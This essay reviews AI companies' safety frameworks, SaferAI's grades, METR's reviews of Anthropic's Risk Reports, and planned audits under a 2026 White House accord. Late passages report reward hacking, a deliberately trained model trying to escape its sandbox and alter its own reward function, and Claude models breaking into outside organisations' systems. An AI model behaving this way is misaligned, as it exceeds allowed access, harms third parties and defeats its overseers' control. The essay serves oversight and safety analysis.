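| A process for noticing new risks once people are using a model | Meta and Cohere 50%; nine companies 10% or less |
| A way to add a new risk to the company's risk models | Meta 75%; ten companies 10% or less |

No company described a process for looking for new categories of risk before release. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal some, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". xAI planned to observe how people used its released models, but apparently only to look for "risks such as the kind contemplated herein", meaning those already in its framework. xAI scored 10% on the second criterion.

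Meta did best because it described most of the steps from discovering a new risk to testing for it. It planned workshops and periodic exercises with experts, accepted that these might reveal "entirely new risk domains", and promised to design new tests for the threats they identified. But the process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so it could miss harm from less capable models. Meta also scored 10% or less for its escalation procedures because it had hardly any written plan for what staff should do in an incident.

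These grades measure companies' promises rather than their practices. Anthropic had already published research on Clio, its open-ended search of conversations, but SaferAI did not count research papers. This rule is defensible because a company can quietly drop a practice it never promised to continue. But the grades can also give credit for promises that companies don't keep. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

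The researchers also graded whether a process existed, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The low scores are good evidence that companies had not publicly committed to looking for unlisted risks, but much weaker evidence about whether they were looking.

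### How confident can a list be?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a more fundamental criticism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the paper as part of a series, but the three writers speak for themselves. They examined versions of five companies' frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025.

They argue that a company can guard against every danger on its list and still not know how much risk it is creating, because the total includes dangers that nobody has thought of. They want developers to estimate how likely they are to have overlooked a dangerous capability, how likely their tests are to miss one, and how much risk would remain after all the safeguards. They say a developer should stop if the total risk exceeds the expected benefits. None of the five frameworks included a process for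 making these estimates.

Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's policy of March 2025. The company promised to make a compelling case that the threats it was not evaluating posed no substantial risk. In the same policy, it recognised that highly persuasive AI could be dangerous but left such AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the subject well enough. They object that not understanding a danger is no evidence that the danger is small. In a later example, Anthropic removed hacking from the policy in the same month its staff discovered how well Mythos Preview could hack.

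Collman and colleagues accept that any probability a company assigns to unimagined dangers would be mostly guesswork. They would still rather the company publish a guess and update it than assume, without saying so, that the missing risk is negligible. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. AI developers have a much shorter record to work from, but they could at least count how many of their serious incidents involved a risk that was on their list at the time.

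The case for specific commitments that companies can revise is mainly about speed. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes if-then commitments as a kind of minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company tries out and improves. Research thorough enough to justify them properly could take decades, so Karnofsky suggests that critics pay less attention to how rigorous a framework is and more to how often the company revises it and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in October 2026, when he defended the company's changes to its framework as necessary for flexibility.

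Collman and colleagues partly agree with Karnofsky. They admire the oil industry's practice of investigating accidents and near misses to turn unknown risks into known ones, which is a form of the learning he recommends. They disagree with him about dangers so severe that nobody could learn from the first case.

### What happened to the frameworks

Revising a framework can make up for an incomplete list of risks only if later versions cover more of what earlier ones missed. Some revisions have instead removed constraints. SaferAI's researchers report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company dropped from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

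In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level safeguards but without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original promise, and that its policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth level.

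SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so its scores do not reflect the February 2026 rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time and readers have to trust its intentions. But Anthropic now has to defend a conclusion about the total risk from its models in new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which may be more useful for unlisted risks than another threshold.

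### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. One part concerns misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities that they could hide, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment throughout their behaviour. If they did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also claims to have considered enough threats, and defends this claim in about two pages.

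This partly answers MIRI's critics, because Anthropic at least makes an explicit argument about problems it has not found. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept its conclusions.

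Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have prevented one. That reason weakens as the models become more capable. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR later found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

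They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that an assessment correctly clears 95% of safe models. If it also wrongly clears 80% of dangerous ones, a good result lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to 8.6%. If it wrongly clears 20%, a good result lowers the chance to 2.3%. A reassuring assessment therefore gives little assurance until someone has measured how often it misses a real problem. Auditing games are meant to measure this using planted flaws.

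Anthropic has published some evidence that a problem could start in training. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that when the company reviewed the tasks it was using for reinforcement learning in April 2026, it found faults in more than 10% of them. Some let a model earn rewards by exploiting a loophole. Researchers then deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, this model tried to escape its sandbox, attack other organisations' systems and change its own reward function. Anthropic did not see comparably dangerous behaviour in its released models, so the experiment shows only what flawed training can do. The company also warned that future incidents could have other causes.

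METR's reviewers were less impressed by Anthropic's monitoring than a reader of the public report might be, because they had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from that report. These examples suggested that the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

A developer can fail to notice gaps in its monitoring even for a listed danger. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, previously missed, in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk, though not above "low". Its safeguards were most mature for these dangers, so there is little reason to assume it would notice gaps elsewhere sooner.

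METR had previously agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while doubting its evidence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field supported the conclusion.

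A lack of public reports is reasonable evidence that a development hasn't happened if people would have noticed and talked about it, but poor evidence if the harm is slow or hidden.

METR got much more access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but the public could not check them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of 15 July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

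Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to the November study. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He thought publishing the details would have helped other companies speed up, which would have made the risks worse. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive contributed.

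### The audits now on their way

Six companies have agreed to regular outside checks. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight: the company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor checks them independently, and a board committee oversees the whole arrangement.

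CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates that the White House announced on 3 December:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim for a first board committee review |

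The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding. An Illinois law, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

The accord's list of risks includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also agreed to make sure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this clause to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The clause is broad enough to cover methods of intrusion that nobody has thought of, but the harm was listed only after it had happened.

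As Mascellino and CNA describe it, the accord does not require auditors to test a failure that is not on the list. Auditors are to assess whether the company's controls work. If they take this to mean testing only the controls the company has built, they will not discover which ones are missing. Auditors in Illinois would have the same problem if they checked only whether a developer had followed its own framework.

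Earlier promises of audits often covered only whether a company followed its own framework. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for roughly annual outside reviews, but of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". SaferAI gave G42 90% for promising annual audits of its compliance with its framework. A company could pass either kind of audit with a framework that left out the next serious risk. SaferAI also gave all twelve companies it rated 0% on whether they had committed to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

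Embedded evaluators might do better because they can follow up on anything that looks odd. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both companies have agreed to let outside experts work inside them. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and talk to staff. It chose Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled.

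### Drills and real surprises

A drill can show whether people would notice a failure and know what to do about it, which an audit of documents cannot. NVIDIA promises in its framework to hold "regular safety drills" to stress-test its emergency plans, and SaferAI gave it 75% for escalation procedures, the highest score it mentions on that criterion. But outsiders cannot tell from this promise how any drills went. Drills also test readiness for unlisted risks much better if the staff who have to respond do not know the scenario in advance.

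Some exercises come fairly close to testing whether a developer is ready for unlisted risks. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's monitors from outside the company. According to ITmedia, Anthropic now also has its models try to break out of their sandboxes so that engineers can find weak points. That is a sensible precaution, but everyone involved knows in advance that the danger is an escape.

Real incidents have tested Anthropic's response without warning. The July 2026 search that revealed Claude's break-ins at three organisations missed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff noticed the missing records in August while collecting material to share with METR.

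The outside investigation had therefore helped to uncover an incident before METR received the material. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million records for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked many more break-ins of this kind, but the scan would have missed a failure that happened entirely offline.
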